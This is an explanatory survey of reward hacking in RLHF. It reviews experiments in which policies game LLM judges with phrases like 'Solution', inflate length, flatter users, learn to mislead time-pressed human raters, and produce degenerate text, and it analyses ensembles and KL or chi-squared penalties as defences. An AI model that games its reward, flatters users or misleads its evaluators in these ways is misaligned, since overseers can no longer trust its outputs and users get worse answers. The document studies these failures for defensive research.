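Some adversarial inputs are very close to what a policy already writes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a policy to answer questions, and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each response against a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it ended up writing only phrases such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge consistently marked as correct.

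The policy didn't need a scramble or a second reward model to find this exploit, because many of its ordinary answers probably began with such phrases and it only had to stop after the first line. In later tests on grade-school arithmetic, the same judge accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct answer 90.5% of the time. A policy that solved 60% of the problems would therefore have earned about 50% more reward by answering "Solution" to every problem.

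Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on several judges. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and GPT-o1 6.0%. Larger judges weren't always safer, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted them only 12.6% of the time, even though it agreed with human graders less often than the 72-billion-parameter one.

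When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the 72-billion-parameter judge's instructions, leaving only the response and the reference answer, its acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on how often training collapses. They trained policies against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge without giving the policies any attack strings, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. Training collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted in five of ten runs on harder mathematics problems and three of ten on grade-school arithmetic. No runs collapsed against a version of the judge that they had retrained on their attack strings.

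Whether a policy finds an exploit can depend on luck, even when the policy, the judge and the questions are the same. If 30% of runs collapse, a team that trained three times would see no problem about a third of the time. These runs give a better estimate of the risk than attack success rates do, because the policy had to find the exploit by itself.

A scalar reward model can fail in a similar way. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. The paper gives this as a single example, without figures, so it shows only that such a failure can happen. The failure also began with a feature people would recognize as a bias, since many ordinary answers contain an apology, and became absurd only after heavy optimization.

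### Image generators and gradients through the reward

Developers of image generators can use more information than a score in training. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. Each step is differentiable, and so is a neural network that scores the picture. A developer can therefore calculate how each of the generator's parameters affects the score and adjust them all to raise it, without waiting for the generator to produce a better picture by chance.

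In 2023 Kevin Clark and colleagues at Google trained Stable Diffusion this way against models that predict how people will rate a picture. Scores rose much faster than with reinforcement learning from scores alone, and moderate training improved the pictures. With too much training against a model of aesthetic quality, the generator made nearly the same high-scoring picture for every prompt. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found the same kind of collapse that year when they sent gradients back through all the steps. They reduced it by sending gradients back through only a random number of the final steps each time.

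These collapsed generators still made pictures, whereas changing pixels directly by following a classifier's gradient usually produces noise. This is probably because the developers changed a generator that had already learned what pictures look like, and its parameters limit how the pixels can change. The aesthetic model also ignored the prompt, so making the same attractive picture for every request was a correct solution to the objective. This example is therefore only partly about adversarial inputs.

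Reinforcement learning can find stranger exploits using only the reward's scores, without its gradients. Kevin Black and colleagues, also in 2023, trained an image generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The reward depended on how another model, which reads images, described the picture. The generator learned to write the number in the picture as text, and the image-reading model accepted this in place of the right number of animals. Image generators learn from many pictures with writing in them, so this one could probably already produce such pictures before the reinforcement learning began.

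### Finding an exploit and spreading it

Once a policy has found an exploit that raises its reward, it can adopt it quickly. Suppose each update triples the odds of writing the exploit. A policy that starts out writing it once in a thousand answers will write it in about 69% of them after seven updates. Starting from once in $10^{20}$ answers, 42 updates would be enough in principle to pass 50%. But a policy that samples 512 answers per update would need about $2 \times 10^{17}$ updates before it could expect to see the exploit once, unless smaller rewards led it there sooner.

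The exploit also has to score higher than the policy's existing answers do on average. The word "Solution" scored about 0.9 on grade-school arithmetic, a large gain for a policy that solves half the problems but a loss for one that solves 95% of them. This is another reason to train with checkable rewards first, as DeepSeek did. Doing so offers less protection when scores have no upper limit, as with the Skywork model, where the best nonsense scored far above GPT-5's answers.

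In these experiments, the exploits that training found on its own were already part of the policy's ordinary output or close to it, such as an opening phrase, an apology or written numbers. The meaningless strings with the highest scores appeared only when researchers changed the search, the objective or both. This supports the view that ordinary RLHF doesn't automatically find its reward model's worst inputs, though the evidence comes mostly from short runs with small policies.

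Longer training weakens that protection even if the reward model stays the same. An exploit that the policy writes once in a million answers will probably not appear in a run of 51,200 answers, but it would appear about 50 times in a run of 50 million.

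## Adversarial inputs and systematic biases

A policy trained against a reward model can learn to give answers that are too long, too flattering or pure gibberish. Researchers call all of these reward hacking, but padding and flattery are systematic biases, while gibberish is an adversarial input. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction between their high-scoring nonsense and earlier exploits. Even a careful reader may find a long, flattering answer more thorough, but anyone can see that the high-scoring strings are nonsense.

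Four checks help to tell the two failures apart:

| Check | Systematic bias | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|
| Look at ordinary answers, before any optimization | The error is already there | The error appears only after a search |
| Score the same answers with a reward model trained from another seed | The second model makes the same error | The second model usually doesn't |
| Ask a person in a hurry | The person makes the same error | The person rejects the answer |
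| Have the same raters compare more answers that contain the error | The error stays or grows | The error shrinks |

The new comparisons in the last check have to include answers that trigger the error. Ordinary answers rarely contain an adversarial input, so collecting more comparisons of them would not correct the error.

Checks for distinguishing adversarial inputs from systematic biases can give conflicting results. An adversarial input for one model sometimes fools another, as happened with image classifiers, so an error that two models share doesn't prove that the problem is a bias.

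### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies against reward models trained on three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to general questions. In Stack, the answer with more upvotes on a technical forum was labeled better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one of them worse, and nobody judged either.

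| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens before and after training | Share of score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, they grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges and measured how much the score rose within each range. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

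The preference for length was already visible in the starting policy's answers. Singhal and colleagues didn't compare seeds, but reward models trained on three unrelated datasets all had this preference.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Policies trained on this rule beat the starting policy about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did (56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack, and 64% against 63% on RLCD). The judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may favor length themselves. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although those answers were longer than the ones from the policy trained on the rule. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged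 repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

The raters' preference for longer answers is also too weak to explain how strongly the reward model favors length. On WebGPT, raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and reward score was 0.72. The reward model gave similar scores to the two answers in most training pairs. Where the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, even in pairs where raters had preferred the shorter one. So the bias comes partly from the data and partly from a shortcut the model learned. More comparisons of the same kind might weaken the shortcut, but they would still contain the raters' preference for length.

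Removing the imbalance from the data worked unevenly across the three datasets. On Stack, balancing the pairs by length lowered the correlation to −0.09, and the trained policy wrote shorter answers than the starting policy while beating the standard trained policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

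### Flattery

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with their mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To test whether human raters encourage sycophancy, researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or agreed more with the user. A simple statistical model then predicted from these labels alone which answer people preferred. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but its effect was modest. No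 single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote answers that corrected the user and generated a convincing answer that agreed, keeping the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging answers to someone else's misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues concluded that more ratings from non-experts may not be enough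 to remove sycophancy.

Unlike the 15,000 pairs, this experiment doesn't test ordinary outputs, because its persuasive answers came from a search. More optimization didn't always make the bias worse. Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy, while best-of-n sampling against the same reward model reduced others. The reward model had also learned more about truthfulness than its scores reflected, since it selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a request for truthful ones.

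*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim about human raters by reanalyzing three preference datasets with a grader that accounts for whether the user was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. So raters seem to reward misplaced agreement on some topics and in some datasets, and a developer who wants to fix this would have to find out which.

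### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

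People shared this bias. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' feedback. More thumbs-up data would probably have made the problem worse. The primary reward signal did disagree with the new one, which suggests that reward models trained on different kinds of judgment catch each other's errors better than reward models that differ only in their random seeds.

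The evidence is OpenAI's own account, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI also mentions other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

### Goblins

A similar explanation applies to a stranger case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

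OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. Training applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Some of the model's own answers then went into later training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too.

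The goblins appeared in ordinary answers, so no search was needed to find them. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so even a careful rater might let it through. The problem is how often the word appears across thousands of answers, which a comparison of two answers can't show. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help much, but counting words would.

### Training that makes people worse judges

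Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained policies to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge under time pressure whether each output was correct. Readers had three minutes. Programmers had ten and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward used in training | Change in share of outputs people approved | Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after |
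|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The reading policies learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming policy produced less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tend to write. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policy improved and misled people far less often.

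Other researchers later re-examined the code and attributed much of this to the setup. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't tell whether an answer was right. The policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of a passage that averaged about 5,000. The researchers estimated that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

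They repeated the run with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. The policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

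The re-examination repeated only one of the three setups, without the human raters. It inspected the programming code but did no more with it, and found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that they hid the passage deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source, and that cutting text short is common in training software. The re-examiners still think that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The experiments show that a policy may learn to persuade when its reward can't detect the truth, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does this.

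### What an ensemble can average away

Reward-model ensembles make the difference between the two failures measurable. Write the score that model $i$ gives to answer $y$ as

$$r_i(y) = q(y) + b(y) + e_i(y)$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is an error specific to model $i$. The average score of $k$ models is then

$$\bar{r}(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i(y)$$

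If the model-specific errors are independent and equally large, averaging five models cuts their typical size to 45% of what it was but doesn't change the shared error $b$. Taking the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't remove $b$ either, because it is the same in all five models.

The nonsense answer from the earlier example has a quality of −5. If one model in five gives it a score of 10 and the others give it −5, its average is −2, and it loses to a good ordinary answer. But if that model gives it 50, its average is 6, and it wins. The lowest score is −5 in both cases. If all five models overrate long answers by 2 points, both the average and the lowest score for a long answer are 2 points too high.

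*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. With best-of-n sampling, up to 12,500 answers per prompt, there was no overoptimization when the researchers used the ensemble's lowest score or penalized disagreement among its models. Averaging the scores did not prevent overoptimization when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

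This experiment favored ensembles because a larger reward model stood in for the human raters. The wrong labels were random, so they had no consistent bias toward length or flattery that every member could learn. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a similar setup and found that three small scoring layers on top of one shared network also reduced overoptimization, with much less compute than three separate models.

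Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that when a policy overoptimized one reward model, its score on another trained on the same data didn't improve, as would be expected if the policy exploited errors specific to the first model. Ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in the fine-tuning seed, probably because members fine-tuned from one pretrained model inherit its errors. But several kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes.

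Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models from different seeds and measured how the size of their disagreement correlated with the gold reward. On ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. On answers from their trained attacker it was −0.70. Part of that correlation comes from the attacker's training, which rewarded it for finding answers that the second model scored badly. Still, the result suggests that an ensemble can flag inputs found by a search but will do little about errors in ordinary answers.

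### Biases pushed until they are absurd

Some errors share features of both systematic biases and adversarial inputs. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and get annoyed beyond 600, but the training data contain nothing over 300. Reward models trained on those data with different seeds may well all learn that longer is better, and give their highest scores to a rambling answer of 2,000 words. The error resembles a bias in that it begins as a trend in ordinary answers and an ensemble would share it. But raters would reject the 2,000-word answer, and new comparisons would correct its score, as with an adversarial input. The reward model that favored apologies probably made this kind of error too.

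If these cases count as adversarial inputs, they support the view that strong optimization will find a reward model's flaws, because ordinary training reaches them without an attacker. If they count as biases, that view loses some of its best examples from ordinary training, and more of the evidence for it has to come from deliberate attacks. A developer could have spotted the trend toward apologies before training by checking which features of ordinary answers correlate with high scores, but such a check would not have revealed the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found.

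The case in which language-model judges accepted the word "Solution" as a correct answer is harder to classify. The input seems adversarial because no person would make that mistake, but judges from several companies made it, which suggests that they share a bias.

Greenblatt's proposal to keep collecting comparisons can handle the apologies, the 2,000-word answer and the word "Solution", because people would mark them all down. It works much less well for flattery because the people supplying the comparisons sometimes prefer it, even though flattery is easy to find without any search.

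## Degenerate text and the KL penalty

Ensembles and new comparisons are meant to correct a reward model's errors. The KL penalty instead relies on the reward model being most reliable near the text it was trained on. Researchers were already using the penalty before RLHF was applied to language models, because policies trained without it produced nonsense.

### A pretrained model as an anchor

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 melodies. They then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules from a music textbook, such as staying in key. They also penalized the network for its KL divergence from a fixed copy of the original, because the rules were an incomplete account of good music.

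For comparison, one network was trained on the rules alone. The fixed copy gave that network's notes a typical probability of 0.026, about the chance of picking a given note at random from the 38 possible. The penalized networks stayed closer to the copy, cut the share of notes in overly repetitive runs from 63% to almost zero, and produced melodies that listeners preferred to the original network's.

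The same method worked less well on strings of characters that encode molecules. The policy could score well by writing "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add rules against both. Even with those rules, it favored simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because carbon was already common in the pretrained model's output. A penalty for drifting from that model does little against an exploit that already has high probability under it. Average drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, while most of the other measures improved.

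In those experiments the reward was a written formula. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) used a value model learned from 14,232 exchanges between people and chatbots. The reward favored signs of a good conversation, such as cheerful replies from the user, and also questions from the bot. Without the KL penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases like "where did you say to me?" The paper attributes this to overestimated values for replies that are rare in the data, an instance of the optimizer's curse.

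With the penalty, the bot wrote recognizable English and became more polite. Raters gave the penalized bots between 3.2 and 3.7 out of 7 for fluency, compared with 2.4 for the same method without the penalty. Users also reacted better to the penalized bots than to the pretrained model, but the penalized bots' quality ratings were no better.

### What came out when the anchor was missing or weak

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2. In one test, the policy had to add 24 tokens of positive text to passages from books, and a classifier trained on Amazon reviews supplied the reward. Without the penalty, the policy wrote almost the same string after every passage, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied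 output produced more varied gibberish with the same score.

These strings are adversarial inputs, and ordinary reinforcement learning reached them from fluent text without a scramble or a second reward model. This makes it less reassuring that policies in the short runs didn't find their reward model's worst inputs. Ziegler and colleagues normally sampled two million continuations per run, about 40 times as many as the answers Huang and colleagues sampled in their dialogue runs. The continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' runs were also very short, which makes gibberish easier to find.

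When people supplied the comparisons, they judged only whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. People preferred the results to GPT-2's own continuations at least 86% of the time. In summarization, the penalty did not stop the policy from learning to copy. On news articles, the policy copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles, perhaps because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Copied sentences are fluent, unlike the gibberish that the penalty is good at preventing.

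A bug then showed that the penalty can keep text natural even when the reward is wrong. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Presumably the first reversal affected the whole training signal, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's original sign. Training therefore still pulled the policy toward natural language while rewarding the text people rated worst. The instructions had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

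Stiennon and colleagues got their overoptimized summaries from a series of policies trained with weaker and weaker KL penalties. One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference model. Nats measure divergence using natural logarithms, so one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so the tokens this policy chose were typically at least 180 times as likely under it as under the reference model.

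### How the penalty prices an unlikely answer

For a prompt $x$, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The training algorithm subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score of each sampled answer. On average, this penalty equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute the divergence in full.

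The solution, $\pi^*$, is the policy that also underlies DPO. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. It is the best policy because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where the first term doesn't depend on the policy and the second is negative unless $\pi = \pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would write the highest-scoring answer every time.

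The formula gives a price for each exploit. Suppose ordinary answers all score about the same, and one exploit scores $\Delta r$ higher but has a probability of only $q$ under the reference model. The exploit becomes more common than all the ordinary answers together when

$$\beta < \frac{\Delta r}{\log(1/q)}$$

For example, a string of 2,048 tokens might be as unlikely as tokens picked uniformly from the Llama 3.1 vocabulary of 128,256. Each token then adds $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.8$ nats to the KL divergence, so the whole string adds about 24,000. The nonsense that Zhang and colleagues found scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. With that advantage, the string dominates the optimized policy only if $\beta$ is below 26/24,000, or about 0.001.

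This calculation assumes that the policy reaches the optimum, that the penalty applies to the raw score of the whole answer, and that only one such string exists. If there were $10^{1{,}000}$ equally good strings, the policy could spread its probability over them, and the KL divergence would be about 2,300 nats lower. The calculation also assumes that the policy has to write the string itself. In the scramble attack, the swap happened after the policy had written its text, so a penalty on the policy's own tokens would not have applied to the first gibberish it submitted.

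The most doubtful assumption is that the string is as unlikely as random tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe their nonsense as full of repetitive fragments, and a language model that has seen a fragment several times usually assigns high probability to further repeats. Suppose the first 100 tokens add 11.8 nats each to the KL and the remaining 1,948 add 0.1 each. The total is then about 1,400 nats, and the optimal policy puts most of its probability on the string at any $\beta$ below about 0.02.

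Exploits close to ordinary text incur an even smaller penalty. An answer that the reference model writes once in a million attempts adds only 13.8 nats, so the same advantage of 26 points would outweigh the penalty at any $\beta$ below 1.9. The penalty is therefore a strong defense against long random strings but a weak one against an apology, a stock opening phrase or flattery.

The KL penalty also gives less protection against degenerate text when answers are short. A random continuation of 24 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 adds about 260 nats to the KL divergence. If ordinary continuations scored near 0, the gibberish that scored +8 would earn a higher penalized reward than they did at any $\beta$ below about 0.03.

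These thresholds do not carry over from one reward model to another, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the spread of the scores. Dividing every score by ten divides each threshold by ten. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model's scores to a variance of 1 on the starting policy's answers, and used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For the style tasks, they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target of 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text.

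### What it does to the gold reward

Stiennon's experiment shows that a policy can drift too far, but not that the penalty is better than stopping early. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI tested whether it is, using a synthetic setup where a larger reward model served as the gold reward and supplied the labels for smaller ones. They trained policies with different penalties and compared them at the same divergence from the reference model.

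At a given divergence, a penalized policy scored higher on the learned reward model than an unpenalized one, but for most divergences its gold reward was no higher. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, as stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings, and most of their experiments used no penalty.

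If the finding holds generally, the penalty is useful mostly because it keeps an unmonitored policy from continuing to drift. Developers still need trusted measurements of quality to decide where the policy should settle. The penalty may help more when combined with other defenses. In the ensemble experiments described earlier, a small penalty removed the overoptimization that ensembles alone only reduced.

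### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a small divergence guarantees anything. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. The answer depends on the *tail* of $X$, meaning how quickly larger values become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive $a$, the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$.

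If the score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an average score as high as anyone likes with a divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a gain $c$ and a much larger threshold $t$.
2. Make answers that score above $t$ more likely until their total probability is $c/t$, keeping their proportions to one another.
3. Make all other answers slightly less likely, again in proportion.

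The favored answers each score more than $t$ and appear a fraction $c/t$ of the time, so they add at least about $c$ to the average. If the reference model exceeded $t$ with probability $\bar F(t)$, the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. For a light tail such as $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, the logarithm is $t$ itself, and the divergence stays near $c$. The table compares that light tail with the heavy tail $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$.

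| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | Gain in average score | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | At least 10 | 0.15 nats | 10 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | At least 100 | 0.003 nats | 100 nats |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | At least 1,000 | 0.00005 nats | 1,000 nats |

In the last row, 999,999 answers in a million are what the reference model would have written, so average quality hardly changes. The reward model gives the policy a far higher average score, but the policy is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They show that the construction applies to language models, because a policy that writes one token at a time can produce any distribution over finished answers.

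The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Under the heavy tail in the table, the reference model's score exceeds 1,000 once in a billion answers, so a run of 51,200 answers would almost certainly never sample one. Kwa and colleagues point out that a policy with a vanishing divergence is only one of many with a high penalized score. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during training, which might improve quality. They are more pessimistic about holding the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the score is large, making the rare exploits more extreme raises it much faster than improving ordinary answers does.

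The positive result assumes that quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and that quality has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. This is also why the winner's quality kept rising with the number of samples in the bell-curve example of best-of-n selection.

Whether the reward model's errors are independent of quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the reward model scores answers exactly, except for mediocre ones with quality between −1 and 1, where it makes large, normally distributed errors. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting strongly for score can't push quality above 1, even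 though better answers exist.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve, which is light-tailed. Only Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail.

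Sampling gives little information about very rare answers, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a gradient-based attack. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. Its probability under the chat model was about $e^{-1340}$. The string was limited to 133 tokens, so its negative log-probability was about 10 nats per token, close to that of random tokens.

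For these reward models, the adversarial string gains very little reward for the divergence it adds. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain roughly 0.02 points. With the same divergence, the policy could instead write only the top 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's own answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would raise the average score by nearly five standard deviations.

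The much higher-scoring nonsense found in 2026 doesn't by itself overturn this result. A heavy tail depends on how many points an exploit gains per nat, and a string that gains 26 points for 24,000 nats gains very little. A repetitive string that took 1,400 nats would gain more per nat, but still far too little for a heavy tail. Nobody has measured the probability that the reference model assigns to that nonsense.

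The measurements also cover only two small models, and the search covered only a small fraction of possible strings. They describe the tail of the score, whereas the theorem about quality depends on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for a light-tailed score to have heavy-tailed errors, but they expect some future rewards to be heavy-tailed. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so the reward of an agent trained on trading profits would be too. Limiting that reward to a fixed range would remove the problem, but the agent would then have no incentive to keep very large losses from growing.

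If reward models are light-tailed and independent errors are harmless, overoptimization needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are not independent, and that answers with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

### Other ways to limit drift

KL divergence is a weak brake on rare exploits because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan propose a different measure in *Correlated Proxies*, the 2024 paper that defined hacking by comparison with a starting policy. They use the chi-squared divergence:

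$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2\right] - 1$$

Suppose training raises the probability of an exploit from one in a trillion to 1%. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats, which most developers would consider tiny, but the chi-squared divergence is 100 million.

This measure also gives a guarantee. Rescale the learned reward and the true reward so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's answers, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them on those answers. If $G$ is the policy's average learned reward, its average true reward is at least

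$$\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The guarantee holds for any error distribution with finite variance, but it weakens quickly as selection gets stricter. With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores, choosing at random from the better-scoring half of the answers gives a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a learned reward of 0.80, which guarantees a true reward of at least 0.25. Choosing from the top tenth gives a divergence of 9 and a learned reward of 1.75, and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

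Laidlaw and colleagues also measure the divergence over the situations a policy ends up in, not just the actions it chooses in each one. One unusual turn of the wheel barely changes a driver's actions but may put the car in a ditch. The difference matters less for a language model answering a single prompt, because the finished text records every token it chose. They report that their penalty reduced reward hacking better than the usual one in four test settings, including RLHF. Kwa and colleagues add that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails whether it is measured over situations or actions.

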